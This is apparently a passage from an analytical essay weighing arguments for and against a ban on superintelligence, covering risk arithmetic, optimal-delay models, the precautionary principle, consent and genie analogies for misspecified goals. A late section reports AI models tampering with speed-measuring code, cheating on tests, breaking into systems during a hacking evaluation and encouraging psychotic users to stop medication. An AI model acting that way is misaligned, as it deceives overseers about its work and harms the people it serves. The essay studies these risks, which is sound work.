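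Kaplan and Gyges also reject premise 5, but mainly because they reject an earlier premise. Kaplan wants experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, and sees beneficial AI as the best protection against harmful AI. Gyges regards AI as a roughly normal science that carries substantial risk, and so favours safety evaluations, release criteria and research into how models work. Gyges also fears that calls for a ban make these harder to achieve. If either came to believe premises 2 to 4, they might well have less confidence in such measures.

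The five premises, if true, support a ban only until methods are good enough, because premise 2 is about present methods. MIRI accepts this and asks for a halt at least until there is scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. That is close to the conditional ban in the October 2025 statement. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill needs a stronger premise, such as that no method will ever be good enough. Yampolskiy believes this, and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Without that premise, supporters of a permanent ban need an objection that would still apply if superintelligence were safe.

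### Possible doom and almost certain doom

People who accept the same premises may differ widely in how confident they are in them. MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% over twenty years a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion put the risk at more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, once gave a range of 10% to 90%.

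A little arithmetic shows how much separates these positions. The probability that premises 1 to 4 are all true is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. To reach 90%, the four probabilities must average about 97%. At 80% each the result is 41%, and at 56% each, which is not much better than a coin toss, it is still about 10%. (The calculation covers only this route to catastrophe, so misuse and other dangers would come on top.)

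An objection can therefore refute one position and barely affect another. If Belrose and Pope persuade someone to lower the probability of premise 2 from 97% to 60%, the total falls from about 90% to about 55%. Doom is no longer almost certain, but the risk is still several times Hinton's lower figure. Gyges explicitly attacks the belief that doom is inevitable, and complains that those who hold it never specify what evidence would change their minds. It is reasonable to demand this of anyone who claims 90%, but the demand does not answer someone who thinks there is one chance in ten. To answer that person, an opponent has to show that at least one premise is very improbable, as Kaplan tries to do with goals, or that one chance in ten does not justify a ban.

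Supporters who claim near-certainty also have a heavy burden, since they must defend every premise at around 97% confidence with few measurements. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested a safety-engineering method on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which they chose because its uncertainty and stakes are both so high. They note that in such cases an argument may have to rest on theory and structure where engineers would normally measure the system itself. Such arguments can show that a danger deserves to be taken seriously, but they can rarely justify 97% confidence in each of four consecutive steps. Supporters of a ban may not need that much confidence, however, if a far smaller chance of extinction would justify one.

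## How large a risk would justify a ban

Supporters of a ban often treat a one-in-ten risk as enough to justify it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a proposal from MIRI's governance team, says that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable". It appeals to consistency with the nuclear industry and many other fields, where society insists on strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

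How much risk is worth taking depends on the benefit. No regulator would license a reactor that had a 10% chance of killing everyone, but a country that refuses a reactor gives up little, because it can build another kind of power station. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline, yet heart patients sensibly accept larger risks in surgery.

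The 10% claim therefore depends on the forgone benefits being comparatively small, and on waiting being reasonably safe and reducing the danger. Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would have downsides, including lost benefits from AI and some risk of authoritarianism, but they judge racing ahead to be worse and do not quantify the comparison.

A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, then after about 13 years, a halt that removed the whole 10% risk would have allowed as many deaths as the expected deaths it prevented. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt they propose might last decades. If superintelligence would do little for medicine, a halt would prevent far more expected deaths than it allowed.

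### A simple rule for delay

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop waiting. Suppose that only people now alive count, and that life after a successful launch would be so long that the years before it hardly matter. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, which falls over time as safety research advances. Let m be the yearly death rate that success would end. After t years of waiting, a share e^(−mt) of today's people is still alive, so the value of launching then is proportional to

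e^(−mt) × (1 − p).

Each year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the proportion m and enlarges the second as p falls. Waiting pays as long as the second effect is bigger, which means as long as

(yearly fall in p) ÷ (1 − p) > m.

With p = 20% and m = 0.8% (roughly 170,000 deaths a day in a population of eight billion), the left side is 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% if safety research lowers p by 2 percentage points a year. That is more than m, so waiting is better. If research lowers p by only half a point a year, the left side is about 0.6%, which is less than m, so launching is better.

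Counting survivors gives the same answers. Launching now, with p at 20%, saves 80% of people on average. After a year's wait, 99.2% of them are still alive. If p has fallen to 18%, a launch then saves 82% of those still alive, or 81.3% of the original number. If p has fallen only to 19.5%, it saves 79.9% of the original number. Waiting breaks even if p falls by 0.64 points a year.

Oddly, if p is not falling, the rule implies that we should launch immediately even at p = 99%, because it leaves out the value of the ordinary lives people would lead in the meantime. It should not be used where the risk is that high, or where success would add only a few years to people's lives.

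It also leaves out future generations, any harm short of death, and whatever people care about besides their own survival. It assumes that one decision-maker controls the launch, which ignores rivals. And it takes the yearly fall in p as given, although a halt could slow the fall by keeping researchers away from the systems they need to study, or speed it up by giving them more time.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

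The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to bring the danger of superintelligence to public attention, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he rejects the comparison between building it and playing Russian roulette. He prefers to compare building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ordinary mortality.

His first model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to life expectancy, the cut-off would be 33%.

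A second model allows for waiting. Bostrom assumes that the present death rate is 2.5% a year, which implies an average of 40 more years of life, and that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. Some of the resulting best waiting times are as follows.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% of its value a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
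| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk. In one of Bostrom's refinements, people value each future year 3% less than the one before. The best wait at 20% risk and 10% progress then rises from 8 months to 2.6 years, and at 50% risk with no progress it becomes best never to launch.

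The choice of death rate matters even more. Because the world's population is fairly young, about 0.8% of people currently die each year, not the 2.5% used in Bostrom's formula. With 0.8%, the 8-month wait becomes more than ten years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Still, much of the model's case against even short delays comes from simplifying the death rate.

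Bostrom's version, the most elaborate, separates the time before anyone can build the dangerous system from the time after. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to test, and assumes that risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year. On those assumptions, the best policy is usually to build quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

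If Bostrom is right about the windfall, a ban on development would come at the wrong time, because it would stop work before the windfall arrived. But he assumed the rates rather than measuring them. The argument from loss of control also gives reason to doubt them, because a misaligned system might behave well while researchers tested it, and might not stay confined during the pause. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

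### Objections to the surgery comparison

A patient who consents to surgery risks only their own life, and their children survive if the operation fails. A failed launch of superintelligence would kill the children too, including those whose parents had refused. This difference matters, since risky surgery is acceptable largely because the person who takes the risk is the one who stands to benefit.

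In the online discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out people's own wishes, such as for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow moral view all things considered, but that it could be part of a better view and was worth working out separately. He also thought that people's concern for their children, which favours delay, might be roughly offset by concern for their ageing parents.

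Another problem is that an average doesn't show how the extra years are distributed. A commenter asked what would happen if only the very rich received the 1,400 years. If 3% of people did and everyone else kept their 40, average life expectancy after a success would be about 81 years. Under the simplest model, it would then be worth accepting a 50% chance of killing everyone in order to lengthen the lives of one person in 33. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years for people who already have many, which reduces this effect, but they still assume that everyone shares in the gains.

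Other commenters asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance of defeating ageing without superintelligence. He writes that if people became confident that other means would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, but he never says how likely such progress is. This likelihood matters for a ban because a law that prohibited superintelligence but allowed specialised medical AI would forgo only the cures that specialised AI could not find. In the delay rule, m should include only the deaths that those cures would have prevented.

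Kulveit predicted that people would cite the paper as support for going faster, regardless of its caveats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The heading fairly describes the paper's direction but not its conclusion, since Bostrom leaves out much that would matter to a government deciding on a ban.

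### Counting future generations

Bostrom's most important omission is everyone who has not yet been born. His much earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), considered them and reached almost the opposite result. Bostrom estimated there that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe forgoes more than ten trillion potential human lives, but he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause would last years or decades. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore saves 1% of an enormous future, which Bostrom calculated would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

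The two papers are consistent. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that destroys the species, and the 2026 paper weighs those two risks. The choice between a launch within months and a delay of centuries may therefore depend less on facts about AI than on whose lives count.

This reasoning supports only a limited delay, partly because humanity might die out from some other cause while it waits, perhaps one that superintelligence could have prevented. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AI against this background risk, which in effect replaces m in the delay rule with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For instance,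 if other causes carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and research removed 3% of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting would no longer be worthwhile once p had fallen to about 3%.

Counting future generations supports a long conditional ban much better than a permanent one. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and never building superintelligence might do that.

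Some people reject the whole approach. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes treating AI as a special case because of extinction, and favours the standard tools used for other policy questions. A participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that if 10^23 potential people count in full, the eight billion who exist become negligible by comparison, and no harm to them could ever matter.

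This is a serious objection to giving future people full weight, but a case for delay doesn't require that. Another participant reran Bostrom's second model, assuming that people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. At 20% risk and 10% progress, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People now alive would still expect to live about 1,008 years, down from 1,120.

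Whether people care that much is disputed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive lived happily to the end. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, whom they often burden with debt. Both are probably right, since most people seem to want humanity to continue but will not pay much for small improvements in the distant future. The rerun suggests that even this moderate concern is enough to lengthen the delay from months to years.

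### Growth against extinction

Supporters of rapid development often promise greater wealth as well as better health. The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In Jones's model, which Bostrom summarises, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

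A one-off gamble with invented numbers shows why curvature matters so much. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units of well-being, on a scale where a 1% rise in income now adds 0.01 units. AI offers ten times today's income at some risk of killing everyone.

With low curvature (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. A tenfold increase in income raises the value of a year from 5 to 7.3, so the gamble is worthwhile up to a risk of 1 − 5/7.3, or about 32%. With higher curvature, where each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the same increase raises the value only to 5.9, and the acceptable risk is 15%. A year can never be worth more than 6 units in this case, so even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 17%.

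Jones also found that the tolerable risk is much greater if AI reduces mortality. In the invented example, combining unlimited wealth with a doubled lifespan raises the limit under high curvature from 17% to 58%, because someone who can already buy everything they want may still value a longer life. Economic growth alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to accept a double-digit risk of extinction. Opponents of a ban have a much stronger case if superintelligence would also greatly extend life, but that benefit is more speculative than growth.

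### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need a value for p, and precautionary reasoning is meant for cases where nobody can supply a reliable one. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this is a reason not to wait for proof of danger before acting, but it does not favour a ban over licensing or any other measure that might be cost-effective.

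A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a risky activity until its proponents show that it is safe. The October 2025 statement takes this form because it would prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that if every option carries some risk, the strong version forbids them all, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it would have treated. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. A supporter would ban superintelligence if they thought only of extinction, but would hurry to build it if they thought only of the 170,000 daily deaths.

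Sunstein still accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under it, governments may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while still considering what they would lose by doing so. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is extinction, while the usual outcome of a ban is that people go on living and dying as they do now, so this principle seems to clearly favour a ban.

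The principle supports a ban only if the ban could not also end in extinction. Enforcing a ban might lead to a nuclear war, and without superintelligence humanity might fail to stop an engineered plague. If both options have the same worst case, the principle favors neither, and governments have to compare how likely extinction is under each. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that the route from AI to extinction is more direct, but that reply also depends on probabilities.

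The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that it is sensible to judge options by their worst cases when three conditions hold. People must lack reliable probabilities, the alternatives to the cautious option must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and people must care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. The main dispute over superintelligence is whether the last condition holds. A healthy 30-year-old who expects a good life without superintelligence may well meet it, but a 30-year-old with a fatal illness does not.

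### Who may impose the risk

People would disagree about a ban even if they all accepted the same value of p. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure but says his is far below the present risk. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so out of self-interest they should accept more risk than people who are young and comfortable.

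Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If each new model carried a 2% chance of causing human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A licensing authority would need to limit the combined risk from all systems, because approving every system below 2% could permit a total risk that almost nobody would accept.

Since individual limits differ, somebody has to decide whose should count. Medicine relies on informed consent, and any patient may refuse. Häggström explains that this does not carry over to superintelligence, because no large engineering project could ever go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. Without that veto, however, some people will bear risks they never agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which voters understand the issue. In *Full speed ahead!*,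 his reply to Bostrom, he calls for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all.

By that standard, no company has permission to build superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll suggests that American voters would have refused it. The argument has the considerable advantage of supporting a conditional ban without a precise estimate of p. It still needs a minimum level of risk above which permission is required, because even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, as Häggström says, and people do not ask the world's permission to do it.

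Opponents can answer that a ban is also imposed on people. A cancer patient whom superintelligent medicine would have saved never agreed to go without it. One participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called this loss a forgone benefit, not a harm: victims may sue the factory that gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year short of discovering the cure. Another replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation.

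The second comparison correctly represents a ban as a use of force. But the surgeon in it endangers nobody else, and people generally accept force against someone who is about to endanger others without their consent. So if the risk is substantial, the consent argument puts a heavier burden on those who want to build superintelligence than on those who want to stop them. The argument does not rule out meeting that burden, and a majority that understood the risk might one day vote to take it.

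### What the experts' estimates measure

Published estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near-certainty. The table gives some of the best known, most of them collected by Scher and colleagues or mentioned earlier. Several date from 2023, before the fast progress of 2026.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | Over 90% | Human extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon |
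| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%; on another occasion, over 50% | Catastrophe from AI, the lower figure over twenty years |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something going very badly wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| 38% of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 10% or more | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at all tasks |

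Only 38% of respondents gave a figure of at least 10%, so the typical researcher in that survey was less worried than the famous people in the table. But researchers who publish at AI conferences are experts in building AI, and few of them study what a superintelligence would do.

Some of the spread comes from estimating different things rather than from disagreement. The catastrophe Amodei estimates could leave most people alive. MIRI's figure assumes that governments do little, while others may include the chance that governments act in time. Some estimates assume that someone builds the dangerous system, while others include the chance that no one does. For example, if a person thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within twenty years, and a 10% chance that it arrives and causes extinction in that time, they imply a 20% chance of extinction if it arrives. The delay rule uses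 the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives, which is 20% here, but interviewers usually ask for the overall chance, which is 10%.

The rest of the spread reflects real disagreement. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate of disaster, so each estimate rests on judgements about the premises of the loss-of-control argument, and modest differences in those judgements compound into large differences in the estimate. The experts also talk to one another, so agreement among several of them on 10% or 20% is weaker evidence than the same number of independent measurements would be. A government could reasonably conclude that p is more than a few percent and less than 100%, but not much more than that.

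The estimates in the table also don't show how fast the risk is falling, which matters for a decision about delay. At p = 20%, the rule favors waiting if safety research lowers the risk by more than 0.64 percentage points a year. At p = 90%, an even smaller improvement would justify waiting, about 0.08 points a year. An expert who is very worried about superintelligence and one who is only moderately worried could therefore both support a ban if they thought it would give researchers time to make real progress.

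## The comparison with genies

People often compare the danger behind these estimates to a genie, in two largely unrelated ways. The first is about how a powerful AI might go wrong, like a genie that grants a wish exactly as worded, with ruinous results. The second is about whether anyone can stop a technology from spreading, since a genie let out of its bottle cannot be put back. People draw opposite lessons from this second comparison. Some conclude that we should think hard before opening the bottle, and others that a ban is futile because the bottle is already open.

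### Wishes granted to the letter

The mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automation with magic as early as 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He noted that a program that learned to play draughts could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He concluded that machines can exceed their designers' limits and may act too fast for anyone to correct them.

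Wiener illustrated this with old stories. A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water, doesn't know how to stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. A machine that had learned war from war games might similarly achieve a win under the games' scoring rules even if the country it was meant to defend was lost.

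These disasters happen when somebody describes the purpose badly and nobody steps in soon enough. A badly worded wish does much less damage if the wisher can cancel it halfway. Wiener thought that if people could not interfere with a machine once it had started, they had better be sure that its purpose was the one they really wanted and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he added that people usually get what they want by watching intermediate results and changing course. He would have hated to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over.

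In one of Wiener's stories, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and frees a genie who has resolved, after centuries inside, to kill whoever lets him out. This story differs from Wiener's others because the genie has his own plan and hasn't misunderstood a wish. That makes him a better picture of the misaligned AI in MIRI's argument than the apprentice's broom.

Bostrom used "genie" as a technical term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the book, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign pursues broad aims without waiting for commands. People can reconsider between commands to a genie, but Bostrom thought this made it less of a safety improvement over a sovereign than it seems. A superintelligent genie that took its first command literally might kill everyone while carrying it out. To be safe,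 it would have to follow the intention behind the command.

Stuart Russell's preferred example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell applies the lesson to existing software as well as to superintelligence. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) summarises the problem with both as systems pursuing the one easily described quantity we tell them to pursue, when we want them to respect the full range of human values.

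### Why more conditions do not make a wish safe

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why the natural fix for Midas's wish, wording it more carefully, might not work. He imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. From the user's point of view, the outcome simply happens.

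The user sets the probability that the pump will reset time after each possible outcome. If an outcome ordinarily has probability p, and the pump resets time after it with probability r, its new probability is proportional to p × (1 − r). For a fair coin, with r at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails, so tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

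1. The pump does not accept English. The user scans in a photograph of the mother and sets the pump to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.
2. The pump has a button for users who regret their wish, with settings that make any future in which someone presses it extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and crushes the user. The button stays unpressed, as specified.
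3. Suppose the user had ruled out explosions by forbidding the building's materials to scatter. The mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.
4. The user could also forbid the walls to crumble, and forbid the pump to wait until the fire is out and a rescue worker can retrieve the body. Other ways for her to leave the building dead or badly hurt would remain.

Each condition removes one bad path, and the pump takes whichever remaining path scores well. The score still measures distance, while the user cares about the mother's life, her health, her peace of mind, and perhaps the family dog. A human rescuer rejects the explosion because it would kill her, without needing a rule against explosions. A list of rules would need an entry for every possible event to replace that judgment.

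Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie that shared all the wisher's standards would be safe, but the wisher would hardly need to make a wish. Writers on AI have found the same problem with other conditions. For example, Bostrom discussed the possibility that an AI forbidden to destroy humanity might freeze everyone instead.

The wish uses a badly chosen measure, the mother's distance from the centre, but whether this leads to catastrophe also depends on how strongly the pump favours greater distance. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying her 40 metres from the centre, and an explosion that would throw her 80 metres has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump doubles an outcome's weight for every extra 10 metres, the explosion's weight rises 16-fold relative to the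 rescue's, and the rescue is still 625 times as likely. If the pump multiplies the weight by 100 for every extra 10 metres, the explosion's relative weight rises 100 million-fold, making it 10,000 times as likely as the rescue.

Language models learn first from text that people wrote, so at first they mostly propose plans a person might suggest. Further training to raise a score can move them away from those plans. The comparison with the pump therefore fits a system that searches very hard for the highest score better than one that mainly imitates people.

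### Machines that understand what people mean

The pump also understands nothing, which is the main relevant difference between it and present AI. Programmers have long wanted something better. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user meant by a faulty instruction and was right surprisingly often. Language models now do this with ordinary speech. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get their mother out of a burning building doesn't have to add that she should be alive. Gyges calls this a paradigm shift, because people in 2026 can convey their meaning and preferences to a computer, which nobody could do ten years ago.

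Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, thinks MIRI should have become more optimistic as a result. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he separates two tasks. One is to specify what people value, so that a machine can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. The other is to make an AI pursue those values. Barnett argues that MIRI used to regard both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, because anyone could ask it which outcomes were good and get sensible answers. Many readers took him to mean that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he denies having said so.

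Barnett has good evidence about what MIRI used to emphasise. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares showed the Disney version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse's broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, described the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a "super-butler", because a mind that had not evolved with us "wouldn’t know what not to do".

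Yudkowsky replied, in the discussion under Barnett's essay, that he had never since 1996 expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He considers it straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions, but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. Because human values are complicated, developers have to get something complicated into the preferences. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the burning-building essay saying that the example was about how much information it takes to describe human values, not about AI.

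The essay partly supports both readings. The rescue fails because the user cannot say what they want, which is a problem of specification, but the only safe genie in the essay is one that shares the user's values. Barnett seems right that people around MIRI expected machines to take much longer than they did to master human language and common sense. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language so well so early. Barnett himself thinks this history matters far less than what MIRI argues now.

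MIRI's main argument now is that knowing what people want differs from pursuing it. Bensinger gave an early version in his 2013 essay *The genie knows but doesn't care*. He was responding to the view, natural at the time, that a superintelligent machine would be clever enough to work out what its makers really meant. He argued that a machine uses its cleverness to pursue whatever aims its makers first gave it, so it could understand their mistake perfectly and have no reason to correct it. One commenter objected that a machine that can overpower humanity must already care about many things, such as having accurate beliefs, and asked why it should be harder to make it care about what humans mean. But accurate beliefs help with almost any aim, whereas doing what humans mean helps with only some.

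This reply works against anyone who infers good aims from good understanding, but Barnett claims more than that. In a restatement a year later, he stressed that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, which is a fact about their behaviour as well as their knowledge. Around 2015, people expected AI systems to follow a literal reading of their instructions to an extreme, but language models generally do not do this.

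Vojta Kovarik, a participant in the same discussion, accepted that today's models care about our preferences in some sense, but said the difficulty is getting powerful AI systems to care robustly. Such systems would need to have no competing aims, apply what they have learned correctly in new situations, and keep doing so when they pursue a goal much harder and for much longer. Kovarik said he would become more hopeful if developers could make a model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

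Someone on MIRI's side of the discussion compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers, which nobody would think solves alignment. An opponent replied that a person on the telephone is slow and lacks the context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions and could use everything the system knows. This reply is fair, and it makes Barnett's point useful in practice, because developers can refer to a model's knowledge of human values instead of writing them out by hand. They would still have to make the rest of the system act on that model's judgments, and prevent it from finding outcomes that the model mistakenly rates as good.

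### Passing the test without doing the task

Recent failures mostly involve models that understand a task but satisfy only its literal terms. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make programs run faster, sometimes tampered with the code that measured their speed. When asked afterwards whether the user had intended this, the model answered no ten times out of ten. The 2026 incidents were similar, because a test no longer measures what its designers wanted to know if a model cheats to pass it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test of hacking ability, and so was the model that set off an alarm at AISI by trying to cheat on an impossible task.

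Yudkowsky and Soares give a sadder example on their book's website, in *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*. ChatGPT seems to know that people with psychosis should sleep regularly and take their medication, yet it has talked such people out of taking it and encouraged their delusions. This shows that a model does not always act on its knowledge of what is right. But ChatGPT need not have had a rival aim. It may simply have been going along with the user, which training on users' approval tends to encourage.

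These cases suggest that a wish to a literal-minded genie is much more like the scoring rule developers use in training than a user's request to a chatbot. A chatbot usually works out what the user means, but training favours whatever raises the score, whether or not the developers would approve of it. If a model scores well when its program passes tests, training may reward it for altering the tests. The developers can add a penalty for that, but the model may then cheat in a way they have not thought of, much as the mother fell from the window once explosions were forbidden.

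Unlike the man with the monkey's paw, developers can inspect the result, change the scoring rule and train the model again. Wiener's second ingredient, the inability to step in, is mostly missing for present systems. The comparison therefore gives limited support to the danger claim. It shows that badly stated aims can do harm even when the machine understands what people want. But that harm would be catastrophic only if people could no longer correct it, and stories about wishes can't show that people would lose that ability.

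### From a bad wish to a ban

The stories also support different policies. In "The Monkey's Paw", the soldier who brought the talisman from India tries to burn it, which is close to a ban. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is dangerous only to someone half-trained, and the sorcerer stops it as soon as he returns, so that story fits licensing better. Wiener, who told both stories, wanted people to keep the means to intervene and to examine their purposes much more carefully, and he doubted that it was always better to rush ahead. But he also wrote in *God & Golem, Inc.* that setting fixed limits to curiosity about automata stultifies human intelligence.

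If the problem is a badly stated aim, the most direct remedy is a better way of stating aims. Russell proposes that a machine should treat a command as evidence of what its owner wants, without ever being certain. A machine told to make paperclips might think it very likely that its owner wants a particular metal rod bent into paperclips, and barely possible that the owner wants the whole world turned into them. It would therefore ask before doing anything drastic. If it began turning the owner's dog into paperclips and the owner lunged for the off switch, it would take this as evidence that it was making a mistake and let itself be switched off.

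Slate Star Codex describes a difficulty with Russell's proposal. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A machine that never considered this possibility could never learn it, while a machine that considered every possibility could learn only what a paperclip was worth to her at one particular minute. Russell admitted that there was no working example of a machine that solved such problems. His proposal also assumes that developers can make an AI adopt the aim of serving its owner's real wishes, which MIRI thinks they cannot yet do.

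Russell's book ended its survey of the debate with a quotation in which believers and sceptics agree that nobody should start trying to ban AI research. Six years later he signed the call for a conditional prohibition, so he presumably thinks that adequate methods are not ready. But the story of Midas had not changed, and it gives little reason to prefer a ban to better specification. Anyone who prefers the ban needs further reasons, such as the speed of AI progress or the failure of attempts to find a remedy.

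Specifying wishes better would not be enough if the wisher wants to do harm. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, fears that science, after granting humanity many wonderful wishes, may grant a "deadly final wish". He points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult. This is a better argument for restricting superintelligence than the Midas story, because it would still apply if alignment were solved. But it depends on how much power the system gives its user and who can get hold of it, and a government might address that risk by controlling access.

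### The genie out of the bottle

The bottle adds the idea of irreversibility to the comparison. If people can open it later but can never close it again, waiting keeps both options, which is a reasonable argument for caution. This argument supports a pause or a conditional ban better than a permanent ban, because the point of waiting is to choose later with more knowledge. It must also be weighed against the downsides of delay, and it requires independent evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, since printing and vaccination cannot easily be uninvented either.

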